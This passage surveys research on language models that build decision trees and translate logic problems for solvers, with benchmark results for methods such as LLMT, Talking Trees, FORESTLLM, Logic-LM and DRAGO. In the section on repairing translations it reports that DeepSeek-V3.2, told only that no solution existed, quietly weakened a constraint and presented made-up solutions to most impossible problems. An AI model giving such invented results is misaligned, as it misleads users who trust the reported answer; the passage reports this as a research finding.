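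This formula doesn't show which way to move a point to get a better tree, so Fidone and colleagues trained another small network to predict a tree's quality from its 60 coordinates. The search starts from 50,000 random points and moves each one ten steps in the direction that raises the predicted quality. It decodes the 500 points with the best predictions, measures the true quality of those trees on the training data, and keeps the best one. The researchers repeat this for six values of λ and choose the tree with the highest F1 on separate cases. TREVIS therefore tests trees on data before it picks one, but it never edits a tree after decoding it.

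On 18 datasets, TREVIS reached an average F1 of 0.841 with 8.9 leaves. CART scored 0.832 with 11.9 leaves on the same features, and GOSDT matched TREVIS's score with 11.1 leaves. DL8.5, another program that searches for the best tree, scored higher at 0.851, but its trees had 19.4 leaves. These figures depend on a large ensemble of trees, which first narrowed each feature down to a few promising thresholds. With all thresholds available, TREVIS's F1 fell to 0.807, below CART's 0.832, though its trees had only 5.7 leaves. TREVIS is also slow, taking about eight minutes per dataset even with the reduced thresholds, while CART took about a hundredth of a second.

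### Trees from feature names

A general language model can write a tree without any table at all. Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2025), in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, gave language models only a task, a list of features and one example of a tree. Koddenbrock and Knauer's *LLM Trees*, the software package for this method, includes a prompt for identifying penguins. In condensed form, it contains the following:

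```
Request: a tree of depth 2 or less that separates
  Adelie, Chinstrap and Gentoo penguins

Example features: length and width of sepals and petals, in cm
Example tree:
  petal width up to 0.8 cm -> setosa
  petal width above 0.8 cm
    up to 1.75 cm -> versicolor
    above 1.75 cm -> virginica

New features: home island (three options), sex, body mass in g,
  and bill length, bill depth and flipper length in mm
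New tree:
```

The model continues the text with a tree for penguins. It has to supply the features, the thresholds and the answers at the leaves from what it learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Since the prompt contains no cases, a hospital could use the method without sending patient records to an AI company.

In a second step, the researchers ask the model to turn its tree into a function in the programming language Python. Separating the two steps means that the model doesn't have to think about code while it designs the tree. For the iris tree, such a function could look like this:

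```python
def classify(flower):
    test_1 = flower["petal width"] <= 0.8
    test_2 = flower["petal width"] <= 1.75
    if test_1:
        species = 0   # setosa
    elif test_2:
        species = 1   # versicolor
    else:
        species = 2   # virginica
    return species, [int(test_1), int(test_2)]
```

For a flower with petals 1.7 cm wide, the function returns 1, which stands for versicolor, and the list [0, 1], which records that the flower fails the first test and passes the second. The function classifies all later cases without the language model. However, people read the text version, so if the conversion contained a mistake, they would see a different tree from the one in use.

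Knauer and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models far less capable than those of late 2026. They limited the trees to depth two and used 13 public and 2 private datasets with at most 500 cases each. They included a public dataset only if a tree of that depth could fit its training data well. For comparison, they used a program that searches for the best tree to fit trees of depth one or two on two thirds of each dataset. They tested these trees and the language models' trees on the remaining third.

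Averaged over the four models, the language models' trees did better than the data-driven trees on 4 of the 15 datasets (27%). Across all datasets they were significantly worse. The median difference in F1 ranged from −0.15 for o1-preview to −0.22 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Both private datasets were among the four successes. One covered 34 patients with a knee ligament injury, and the task was to predict whether their cartilage would change abnormally within a year of the injury. The best data-driven tree tested only height. GPT-4o's best tree tested cartilage thickness, whether the knee had remained stable without surgery, and a scan measurement of the cartilage's deeper layers. On the split where each did best, GPT-4o's tree had an F1 of 0.83 and the data-driven tree 0.67. With so few patients, an algorithm can easily pick up an accidental pattern, which general medical knowledge helps to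 avoid. The result is also uncertain because each test set contained only about 11 patients.

The tests inside the trees were more useful than the trees' answers. Knauer and colleagues had each model write five trees per dataset. They then gave a small neural network the original features along with a list of which tests each example passed and failed. The network did significantly better with tests from Gemini's trees than with tests from data-driven trees. But because the network makes the final decision, the procedure is no longer readable.

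### Memorised datasets and meaningful names

A language model may have been pretrained on a public dataset and on articles that analyse it. The tree it writes could then draw on the cases that researchers use to test the tree, even though the prompt contains none. To check for this, Knauer and colleagues asked the models to name a dataset's features, reproduce the start of its file and complete rows and individual values. At least one model showed knowledge of 7 of the 13 public datasets, and at least one had partly memorised 8 of them. A model can fail these checks even if it was trained on the data, so the researchers warn that their results on the public datasets may be too optimistic.

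They report the results separately for datasets with and without such signs. The table gives the median F1 in each group:

| Datasets | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Data-driven tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 public, with signs of knowledge or memorisation | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 3 public, without clear signs | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 private | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

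If memorisation had strongly inflated the scores, the models should have done better on the datasets in the first row than on the other public datasets, but they didn't. Their trees compared best with data-driven trees on the private data, which the models can't have memorised. So memorisation is probably not the main reason for the successes, though two of the four were on public datasets with signs of memorisation. The groups are too small and too different to rule out a moderate effect.

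The method also needs meaningful feature names. Knauer and colleagues excluded datasets with names such as "xs" and "ys", because a model can't connect these with anything it has read. They didn't test how much replacing informative names with uninformative ones would worsen the trees. Related evidence comes from a bankruptcy dataset, where adding a description of the data to the prompt raised the F1 by 0.18 for o1-preview, 0.13 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4o, but only by 0.02 for Claude.

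### Knowledge from tables and knowledge from text

MetaTree doesn't receive the names of the columns, so renaming them wouldn't change its tree. Its training on other tables taught it how to choose splits, but no facts about subjects such as knees or penguins. Knauer and colleagues' language models receive the column names but no cases, so their trees would stay the same if the diagnoses in the table were shuffled. These models can't adjust a threshold to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the medical literature, whereas MetaTree takes every threshold from the table.

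Wang and Johansson (2026), in *MotherTree*, compared both approaches with CART on 64 datasets. Their network, MotherTree, reads a table and writes all the tests of a depth-five tree at once. It has a slot for every test and leaf, and each slot uses information from the slots above it in the tree. Wang and Johansson trained the network on artificial tables, without example trees, by adjusting it until its trees classified the cases well. In a tuned version, training continues on the tree itself, using the new task's data.

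The table shows their results with up to 200 training cases per task, for two collections of datasets. The figures are ROC AUC scores.

| Method | TabArena, two classes | TabArena, more classes | OpenML, two classes | OpenML, more classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.670 | 0.779 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| MetaTree | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.705 | 0.731 |
| Language model (Knauer and colleagues' method) | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.739 |
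| MotherTree | 0.692 | 0.698 | 0.766 | 0.764 |
| MotherTree, tuned | 0.680 | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.804 |

MetaTree and the language model scored below CART in every column. MetaTree did much worse against CART than in Zhuang and colleagues' own tests, but the conditions were also harder. All trees had a maximum depth of five, while MetaTree had trained on depth two, and it could use only 10 features even when a dataset had more. Wang and Johansson also tuned CART's settings for each task. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is newer than the models Knauer and colleagues used, but it ran with its reasoning mode off, so the result doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do.

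MotherTree beat CART on tasks with two classes and lost to it on tasks with more than two. Tuning MotherTree closed most or all of that gap. With 1,000 training cases, CART also beat the untuned MotherTree on two-class tasks, so what the network had learned from other tables helped mainly when the new table was small.

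## Decision trees built step by step with data and tools

MetaTree builds a tree using only a table of cases, while a language model that writes a tree from a single prompt uses only what it has learned from text. A procedure that builds the tree in stages can use both sources and have an ordinary program do the counting.

Language models are poor at the counting. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that language models classifying the rows of a table directly did significantly worse than simple traditional methods on 11 tasks. The experiments ruled out several popular explanations for the gap, including the format of the table and the precision of its numbers.

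### Single tests and whole paths

In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of rules written by the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B. The first kind were separate rules with a single condition each, such as "if glucose is at least 140, then diabetes". The second kind joined conditions with "and", as on a path through a tree. Both sets contained the same total number of conditions, either three or four.

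The researchers computed two scores, coverage and accuracy. Coverage is the share of cases for which at least one applicable rule gives the right answer. Accuracy is the share of applicable rules that are right, averaged over all cases, counting a case as 0 if no rule applies. The table gives the averages over eight datasets, with 100 sets of each kind per dataset.

| | Separate rules | Paths |
|---|---|---|
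| Coverage, three conditions | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Accuracy, three conditions | 41.6% | 38.4% |
| Coverage, four conditions | 60.6% | 45.2% |
| Accuracy, four conditions | 50.7% | 39.5% |

On Nursery, a dataset of nursery school applications, however, paths were slightly more accurate than separate rules with both three and four conditions. The comparison's design also favours separate rules, because both scores penalise a set that leaves cases uncovered, and a path such as "glucose at least 140 and BMI at least 30" applies to fewer people than either condition alone. A complete tree avoids this weakness of a few loose paths because it covers every case.

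Qiu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B two labelled examples per class and had it write a whole decision tree in a single reply. The trees classified 62.3% of test cases correctly on average, or 63.4% when the model reasoned step by step first. CART reached 63.7% with the same examples, and LLMT, the researchers' own staged method, reached 75.3%.

The language model's contribution depends heavily on feature and class names. Qiu and colleagues had four language models classify cases directly, first with the real names and then with placeholders such as "Feature 2" and "Class 0". Across six fairly recent datasets, hiding the names lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by about 20 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 21 to 33 points on a dataset about student behaviour in online exams. That dataset was released after the newest of the four models, so memorised records can't explain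 the effect there.

The average probably overstates the value of feature names, because the researchers hid the class names too. On a task with two grades of brain tumour, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 89% to 34%, which is worse than guessing. Without class names, a model can find a real pattern and still swap the labels.

### Estimating what CART would count

A decision tree can also be built in stages without any training cases. *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, 2025) kept the structure of CART but had a language model, GPT-4o mini, supply the numbers that CART would take from data.

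At each node, the model proposes one split per feature, such as "glucose above 140". It then estimates the probability of each class on both sides of each split. For example, it might put the chance of diabetes at 85% for people with glucose above 140 and at 70% for those with a BMI above 30. A program uses these estimates to compute the Gini impurities and choose one of the splits. The prompts for lower nodes include the conditions on the path to that node and the earlier estimates. A branch ends when one class reaches a probability of 90% or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

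Carrasco and colleagues have no case counts, so they replace CART's weighted average with the harmonic mean of the two impurities:

combined impurity = 2 × G₁ × G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)

They chose it to penalise splits that leave one branch much more mixed than the other, but it tends to reward them. Suppose one test produces two branches, each with 90% of its cases in one class. Each branch has an impurity of 0.18, and the combined value is also 0.18. A second test separates a group in which 99% of patients are ill and leaves the other branch evenly mixed. The impurities are 0.02 and 0.5, which combine to 0.038, so the program chooses the second test. If the nearly pure group contains only one patient in a hundred, this test is almost useless, and CART would give it an impurity of about 0.495.

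The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which varies a great deal between subjects. The CART trees grown from 32 examples had a maximum depth of seven, and those grown from all the data had a maximum depth of three.

| Dataset | Language model's tree, depth 3 | Language model's tree, depth 7 | CART, 32 examples | CART, all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 75 | 74 | 62 | 76 |
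| Credit | 33 | 56 | 60 | 76 |
| Weather | 49 | 50 | 84 | 86 |
| Liver damage | 83 | 83 | 88 | 93 |
| Presidential approval | 39 | 41 | 64 | 70 |

On diabetes, a tree built without any patient data did nearly as well as one built from all of it. On liver damage, it was also more useful than it appears from the figures, because a program that always answers "healthy" would score about 88%. The approval data come from a 2024 survey about Chile's government, conducted after the model's training data ended. On those data, the trees did worse than a coin toss.

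The most informative failure came on the weather task, which is to tell sunny from rainy conditions using measurements such as temperature and humidity. GPT-4o mini was right 88% of the time when it classified the records directly, yet the tree of depth three gave practically the same answer for every record. Evidently the model could tell the two kinds of weather apart, and the failure arose in proposing splits and estimating probabilities. Carrasco and colleagues had already found one cause of such failures during development. The model overestimated probabilities when it had little information, and some trees stopped at a single node until the researchers added warnings against overconfidence to the prompts.

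Building a tree in stages doesn't seem to help by itself. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison on eight datasets, Carrasco and colleagues' staged procedure averaged 56.4%, while Knauer and colleagues' trees from a single prompt averaged 62.6%. Carrasco's team hadn't released its code, and Qiu's team rebuilt the procedure from its description, so the original might do somewhat better.

### Tests from a model, order from examples

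LLMT adds only a few real cases. It first gives the language model the names and descriptions of the features and classes, but no cases. The model writes at least ten tests and rates from 0 to 10 how well each should separate the classes. For diabetes, its list includes "glucose below 140" with a score of 10, "BMI below 30" with 9 and "age below 30" with 8. Qiu and colleagues call these tests "rules", although they have no conclusions.

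A program then arranges the tests into a tree. At each node, it considers the highest-scoring tests that the path hasn't used yet and picks the one that gives the lowest Gini impurity on the labelled examples. It moves to tests with the next-highest score only if no test at the current score lowers the impurity.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with four patients, two of them diabetic. The tree starts with BMI although glucose had the higher score. Under the procedure, this can happen only if all four patients had glucose below 140, so the glucose test didn't separate them. The BMI test separates one healthy patient from the other three, which lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.333.

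In the last stage, the language model receives the conditions on the path to each leaf and estimates a probability for every class. If a class other than the leaf's current answer gets more than 0.7, the program changes the answer to that class. This step raised accuracy by about 8% on diabetes and 2% on Spambase, a collection of emails.

With two examples per class, LLMT averaged 75.3%, compared with 70.1% for FeatLLM, which has a language model design features for a simpler classifier, and 67.6% for logistic regression. TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on artificial tables, averaged about 74.8% on the same eight datasets, but people cannot read how it decides. On three further datasets with more than 100 features each, LLMT averaged 54.6%, FeatLLM 53.6% and CART 49.9%. Each test set had at most 100 cases, so small differences on a single dataset are weak evidence that one method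 is better.

LLMT also uses few tokens, since it needs only one request for the tests and one for each leaf. It used 3,300 to 6,400 tokens per tree on three datasets. A method that has the model propose and vote on tests at every node used 10 to 22 times as many, and Carrasco and colleagues' procedure used more than 30 times as many. Trees written in one pass took about as many tokens as LLMT's.

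### When knowledge and examples disagree

The examples have less influence in LLMT than the description of the method suggests. LLMT chooses a test with a score of 10 over one with a score of 9, even if the first barely lowers the impurity, say from 0.5 to 0.48, and the second separates the classes perfectly. The examples can rule out a test that doesn't lower the impurity at all, but they can't otherwise override the model's ranking.

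On the diabetes dataset, LLMT built ten trees from different random samples of 8, 16 or 32 examples, and every tree classified exactly 77 of the 100 test cases correctly. The tree that Qiu and colleagues print for this dataset has a single test, "glucose below 125", and most of the ten trees were probably identical or nearly so. LLMT was very stable here, and its 77% accuracy beat the 68.6% that CART reached with 32 examples. However, increasing the data from 8 to 32 examples did not improve LLMT's accuracy.

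*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) notes that when a language model gives nearly the same answer every time, one can't tell whether it is drawing on stable knowledge of the subject or recalling a familiar dataset. The model could be recalling the diabetes records, which date from 1988 and have appeared in machine-learning courses and papers ever since.

If the model's knowledge is wrong, a few examples may not correct it. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) measures this for language models that predict numbers from up to five examples. When the features had no names, five examples that contradicted the usual relationship moved a score for the relationship's direction to −0.86, close to a full reversal. With the names visible, five such examples moved the score only to −0.24. On one of the 12 tasks, about soil strength, the predictions followed the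 names even when all five examples contradicted them.

The leaf review makes LLMT especially vulnerable to this error. The prompt for the review contains the path and the descriptions of the features, but none of the labelled cases in the leaf. At a clinic that mostly treats type 1 diabetes, which often affects people of normal weight, all ten example patients with a BMI below 30 might be diabetic. If the model estimates a 75% chance that a person with such a BMI is healthy, the program still changes the leaf's answer to "healthy", because the estimate is above the threshold of 0.7. That threshold is the same whether the leaf holds one case or fifty.

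A tree can fail in the opposite way if it follows too few examples too closely. On Nursery, with three examples, CART classified 35.1% of test cases correctly, compared with 76.2% for LLMT. With 12 examples both scored about 78%, and with 48 LLMT led CART by four points, though logistic regression did better than both. Knowledge from text is most valuable when data are scarcest, but that is also when errors in it are hardest to detect from the data.

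### An agent that edits trees

LLMT fixes the order of the stages in advance. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a language model a set of tools and lets it choose the next step. The model works as an agent, using the result of each action to pick the next one. In each of at most 20 cycles, it writes down a plan, runs a short program and reads the output.

The tools let the agent print a tree with numbered nodes, find the cases that reach a node, prune a branch back to a leaf, and replace a branch with a new one. The agent can write the new branch itself or have CART grow it from the cases at that node. It also has standard Python packages for analysing data, and it can score each version of the tree on a validation set of cases that it doesn't use to grow the tree.

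In one run, the agent had to predict whether members of a fitness club would attend a class they had booked. It first filled in missing values. It then grew several ordinary trees, kept the best and listed how many people reached each leaf. Next it tried small new branches at the two largest leaves and planned to keep only edits that improved the validation score. Later it added features of its own, such as whether a class fell on a weekend and whether the member had booked at least a week ahead.

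Yakushev and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, on 17 datasets of at most 2,500 cases, using five splits of each. Each tree took up to ten minutes to build and cost up to $0.30. In the main comparison, the agent's trees beat CART with tuned settings on every dataset except one about used cars, where their error was 0.1% larger. In a more detailed comparison in the same paper, the agent's trees won on 15 of the 17 datasets.

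Some of these wins are too small to mean much. On a chemistry dataset, the agent's ROC AUC was 0.854 and CART's was 0.852, a difference well within the variation between splits. The clearer gains include a rise from 0.800 to 0.818 on the fitness data. The agent's trees were also smaller, averaging about 21 leaves compared with about 80 for tuned CART.

Methods that people can't interpret still outperformed the agent's trees on most datasets. On a marketing dataset, the agent's tree had a ROC AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.919 for TabPFN. In predicting the noise of aircraft wings, the tree's typical error was 2.96, almost three times TabPFN's 1.05. The tree did better at predicting insurance costs, with an error of 4,440 compared with 4,717 for TabPFN.

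### Where the agent's gains come from

When GPT-5 had to write an improved tree in a single reply instead of working in cycles, ROC AUC on the fitness data fell from 0.818 to 0.692 and error on the wing data rose from 2.96 to 5.36. Since the model was the same, this is strong evidence that working in steps produces better trees.

Editing the tree seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. It usually accounted for under 10% of the agent's function calls, while exploring the data and constructing features made up about half. Yakushev and colleagues also ran ordinary CART on the features the agent built. This simpler combination had a lower error than the agent's tree on the wing data, but the agent's trees were better on 12 of the 17 datasets.

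The meaning of the feature names also seems to matter less here than in LLMT. One experiment replaced the description of the data with that of an unrelated dataset. The ROC AUC on the fitness data hardly changed (0.803 instead of 0.800), and the error on the wing data rose from 3.62 to 3.85. The same kind of tree with the correct description had an error of 2.96 in the main comparison, so the difference between runs is larger than the increase from the wrong description. An agent with a thousand cases can discard a mistaken idea after one test, which LLMT can't do with only four cases.

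To check for memorised solutions, Yakushev and colleagues shuffled the values in every column and the labels of the training and validation cases, but left the names unchanged. The agent's trees then did no better than guessing on unshuffled test cases, so the researchers conclude that the trees depend on the training data. However, the agent could still have remembered a good tree for the real dataset. It would have dropped that tree after it scored poorly on the shuffled validation cases, but kept it when it scored well on the real data.

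An agent that tests many edits on one validation set will keep some that helped only by chance. On a credit dataset, the agent's trees had a ROC AUC of 0.805 on validation cases and 0.717 on test cases. CART was also tuned on the validation set, and its score fell from 0.761 to about 0.70. The agent's trees still scored higher on the test cases, but their validation score overstated their test performance by more.

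*Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) also combines a language model with repeated testing, but its system, LLEGO, evolves a population of trees instead of using a single agent. Over many rounds, the language model produces new trees from existing ones. The paper reports that LLEGO finds better trees than existing methods and searches more efficiently than evolution without a language model.

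### Requirements in plain language

An agent can also take into account wishes that nobody has turned into a formula. Yakushev and colleagues tried three kinds.

In the first experiment, they removed glucose from the diabetes data and told the agent that the feature would be available later. The resulting tree did about as well as one built with the glucose values and better than one built without any mention of glucose. CART can't split on a missing feature because it has no values from which to choose a threshold. The prompt gave the agent a strong hint by calling the missing feature "very important for predicting diabetes". The agent still had to supply the direction and the threshold, but the link between glucose and diabetes is very well known.

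The second experiment used census records in which income differs by sex. The researchers asked for a tree that was as gender-neutral as possible, even if that made it less accurate. They measured the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions, and the same difference among people whose true label was positive. Both differences fell significantly. CART could also reach small differences, but only after the researchers wrote a special objective for it and ran 1,000 trials per split, and its ROC AUC then dropped by about 0.1.

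According to its notes, the agent removed marital status and the "husband" and "wife" categories, which reveal a person's sex, and gave women's records more weight. It also planned to raise the predicted probabilities in leaves that contained mostly women. Someone who reads only the finished tree couldn't tell that the agent had raised these probabilities.

A related test on school performance data shows that an incomplete request can make a tree less fair. The prompt mentioned gender but not parents' education, which the researchers also measured. The largest gap between either gender's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate fell from 10% to 7%. Across both attributes, the largest gap rose from 10% to 20%, because the tree treated people with differently educated parents less equally than before.

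The third requirement was monotonicity, which means that a prediction may move in only one direction as a feature increases. A lender might require that more debt never lowers the estimated risk of default. For each test case, the researchers varied the feature and checked whether the prediction ever moved the wrong way. If B is the number of cases without a violation and A the number with at least one, then

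index = (B − A) / (B + A)

The agent's trees scored 1.00 on three datasets and 0.99 on the fourth. Trees from CART, which had no such instruction, scored between 0.00 and 0.83. LightGBM, a program that builds trees under formal constraints, scored 1.00 on all four and guarantees that result, whereas an instruction in a prompt does not. But the agent produces an explicit tree with a limited number of leaves, so a program could check the constraint exactly before anyone uses the tree.

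### Forests

A common way to make trees more accurate is to grow several and combine their predictions by vote. *FORESTLLM* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this with trees designed by GPT-4o. At each node, the model receives the labelled cases, a summary of many unlabelled ones and the path so far. It proposes splits and rates how plausible each is as a cause and how well it fits the evidence. These two ratings replace Gini impurity. The model also assigns the answer at each leaf, using the path and a few similar labelled cases. This avoids LLMT's blind review but requires sending the labelled records to the company that runs the model.

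The forest has nine trees with a maximum depth of three, or five when there are more labelled cases. With four labelled cases, it had an average ROC AUC of 0.786 on 13 datasets, compared with 0.656 for TabPFN, 0.616 for an ordinary random forest and 0.576 for CART. The other three methods didn't use the unlabelled cases. With 16 labelled cases, the forest's score rose only to 0.797, so most of its performance must come from the language model's knowledge and the unlabelled cases. Extra labels also made little difference for LLMT on diabetes.

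Qiu and colleagues also combined LLMT trees into forests for their three datasets with more than 100 features. Average accuracy rose from 54.6% for single trees to 67.3% for forests of 5 to 30 trees.

The more accurate result is also harder to read. In a forest of nine trees with depth three, a case follows nine paths instead of one, with up to 27 conditions, and the answer depends on how the votes add up. Changing one tree may not change the answer, because the other eight can outvote it. A single tree that gave the same answers as the forest could need up to 8⁹ leaves, or about 134 million, although many of those leaves would combine conditions that contradict each other.

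*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) analyses how hard it is for a computer to explain the answers of combined decision trees. A program can find explanations efficiently when there are few trees, but the problem becomes intractable under standard assumptions as the number grows, even if every tree is tiny.

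## Rules written for a single problem and run by a solver

A decision tree applies to a whole table of similar cases, but a logic puzzle or an exam question usually comes with rules that hold only for that problem. A language model can translate the text of such a problem into logic or code, a step called formalization. A solver, an ordinary program that derives what follows from a set of logical statements, then works out the answer.

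### From sentences to a derived answer

Take this problem: "The cat is blue. If someone is blue, they are nice. If someone is nice, they have friends. Does the cat have friends?" The language model might write:

```
Fact:   Blue(cat)
Rules:  Blue(x) → Nice(x)
        Nice(x) → HasFriends(x)
Query:  HasFriends(cat)
```

The solver looks for facts that satisfy a rule's condition. Blue(cat) satisfies the first rule's condition when x stands for the cat, so the solver adds the fact Nice(cat). That fact satisfies the second rule's condition, so the solver adds HasFriends(cat), and the answer is yes. A solver can also work backwards from the query, as MYCIN usually did.

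Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind, *LOGIC-LM*. They gave a language model the grammar of a logical language and a few sample translations, and had it translate each new problem. They used four solvers. Pyke handles simple facts and rules, while Prover9 also handles statements about "all" or "some" things. Given a set of constraints, a third program assigns values, such as the positions of five books on a shelf. Z3, the most general of the four, handled analytical puzzles from law school admission tests. A last step turns the solver's output into an answer in English.

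On five sets of logic problems, Logic-LM improved accuracy by an average of 39.2% over language models that answered directly and 18.4% over chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in words before answering. The answer always follows from the translation of the problem, but from the original text only if that translation is right.

Lyu and colleagues proposed a closely related method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, in the same year. Their language model writes code suited to the task, and the matching interpreter or solver runs it. In *FLARE* (2024), Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues retested the method on nine sets of questions. With GPT-3.5, it beat chain-of-thought prompting on questions about dates (73.5% against 69.9%) but did far worse at judging whether statements about sports are plausible (52.3% against 95.8%).

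With three other general-purpose models, Faithful Chain-of-Thought scored exactly 0 on at least six of the nine sets, because it gives no answer when the code doesn't run. The same models wrote runnable code at least half the time in Arakelyan and colleagues' own system, so the zeros may be partly due to the models' trouble with the code format that Faithful Chain-of-Thought required.

FLARE, a system by Arakelyan and colleagues, replaces the solver with the language model itself, which writes a logic program and then simulates running it. This allows looser reasoning about questions for which exact rules are hard to write, such as "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" But without a solver, the answer no longer has to follow from the program.

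### Where a solver helps

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares the two approaches using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best solver version for each task.

| Task | Reasoning in words | Code and solver |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, working back from the answer | 90.3 | 87.8 |
| School arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 |
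| House puzzles, easy | 77.9 | 96.8 |
| House puzzles, hard | 8.9 | 62.1 |
| Deriving a statement from everyday facts | 81.8 | 27.4 |

In the house puzzles, a list of clues determines who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. Five houses with five such features allow 120⁵ arrangements, or about 25 billion. A solver can repeatedly try a value and go back when it runs into a contradiction. GPT-4o tended to reason forwards from the clues instead, and failed when the puzzle required trial and error.

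The last row shows the opposite problem. Everyday text leaves obvious things unsaid, and a solver can't use a rule that nobody has written down. The measured gap is probably somewhat larger than it should be, because the prompt for this task didn't include a sample program. Adding a sample program to the prompt for the hard house puzzles raised the score from 26.5% to 62.1%.

Newer models have less need for a solver. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) reports that reasoning models from 2025 were almost perfect on the hardest problems in PrOntoQA, one of Logic-LM's test sets. Much smaller models using Z3 did about as well with a fraction of the compute.

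Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested Gemma 4 31B, a model with freely available weights, on 77 problems such as seating plans and timetables. Reasoning in words solved 98.7% of them and the solver route 84.4%. The solver route solved every problem in six of the seven categories but none in duty scheduling, where the translation has to express counts of workers across a whole roster. Even where it isn't more accurate, a solver can prove that a plan is the best possible or that no plan exists, which a language model's answer can't guarantee.

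### Repairing a translation

When a solver can't run a translation, it returns an error message. Logic-LM then prompts the language model for a new version, giving it this message, the faulty translation and examples of common mistakes. It repeats this until the error disappears or it reaches a limit. In He and Wang's tests, retrying helped most with the programming language Prolog, in which GPT-4o made many syntax errors. GPT-4o's accuracy on arithmetic with large numbers rose from 49% with one attempt to 71% with up to ten.

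Error messages don't help when a translation runs but has the wrong meaning. Suppose the model reverses the last rule about the cat and writes "if someone has friends, they are nice". The solver then derives that the cat is nice but nothing about friends, so it returns "unknown" without an error.

Most translation mistakes by current models are of this kind. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On logic problems, repairing only the translations that caused solver errors was no better than no repair, because nearly all the wrong translations ran without errors. Across five benchmarks of logic, constraint and planning problems, having a model review its own translations broke 11.8% of the correct ones, and it broke more translations than it fixed.

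The DRAGO system uses an ordinary program to look for faults. For logic problems, the program checks, for example, whether the translation uses names consistently and whether its premises contradict each other. The language model then receives the specific findings and writes a revision. DRAGO accepts the revision only if it runs and has fewer faults than before, and it applies extra checks when the revision would change the answer.

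On a hard set of logic problems, Haiku answered 77.1% correctly without repair, 74.4% with self-review and 89.4% with DRAGO. Across the five benchmarks, DRAGO broke only 1.3% of correct translations. Its acceptance test was important in keeping that figure low, because the program also reported faults in 42.6% of the correct logic translations from the two Claude models. DRAGO can still miss an omitted premise, because the remaining statements may run without a visible fault. Vaccarino and colleagues scored the logic problems by their final answers, so a wrong translation that happened to give the right answer counted as a success.

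The content of the feedback matters too. If a solver finds that no solution exists, either the problem has none or the translation is too strict. Sarkar's system identifies a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that can't all hold but would be consistent if any one were removed. It finds this set by testing constraints one at a time and dropping each one if the rest still conflict without it. The language model then receives the set and checks whether it mistranslated one of the constraints.

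One test problem is to colour four points with three colours so that connected points have different colours. All four points are connected to each other, so this is impossible. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that the solver had found no solution, it weakened the rule about connected points and returned a "solution" in which two of them had the same colour. When it was shown the conflict, it kept the rule unchanged and correctly reported that there was no solution.

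DeepSeek made up solutions to 11 of 14 impossible problems after the bare message and to one after seeing the conflict. It made up none when it answered without a solver, so a poor repair loop introduced an error that the model didn't otherwise make. The stronger Gemma model made up no solutions under either form of feedback.

In *SymbolLKG*, Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combined error messages with an automatic choice of solver. Their system turns the text into a network of facts, rules and constraints, picks a solver, and allows three attempts. It averaged 78.7% on Logic-LM's five problem sets, against Logic-LM's 74.5%. But SymbolLKG ran on Llama 3.3 70B, while at least three of the five Logic-LM scores match those Arakelyan and colleagues list for GPT-4, so the difference may not come from the method. SymbolLKG also took about two minutes per problem.

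### Rules proposed from examples

Some problems give examples instead of rules. Here is one about lists of numbers:

```
[2, 2, 2, 2]                     →  [2]
[10, 3, 39, 93, 93, 3, 10, 39]   →  [93, 39, 10, 3]
```

The first example fits many rules, including "keep the first number" and "remove repeats". The second example rules out both, since they would give [10] and [10, 3, 39, 93]. "Remove repeats and sort from largest to smallest" fits both examples. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) states the requirement formally as

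B ∪ P ⊨ E

where the background knowledge B and the proposed program P must together imply all the given examples E.

A language model can propose rules for a single problem, and a computer can run them on the problem's examples. Ruocheng Wang and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and called it Hypothesis Search. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 100 list problems that earlier researchers had used to test people.

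For each problem, the language model writes 64 possible rules in English and condenses them into eight. It then writes eight Python programs for each of these rules. A program that reproduces every example goes on to the final test. If a program fails, the model is given the error or the mismatch and can revise the program up to three times. If no program fits every example, the system uses the one that fits the most.

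The method solved 62% of test cases and learned about as many of the 100 rules as people did. GPT-4o did clearly worse when it wrote a program directly from the examples. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of stating rules in English, because the direct method had no chance to test and revise its program. Hypothesis Search also makes many requests to the language model, up to 257 per problem.

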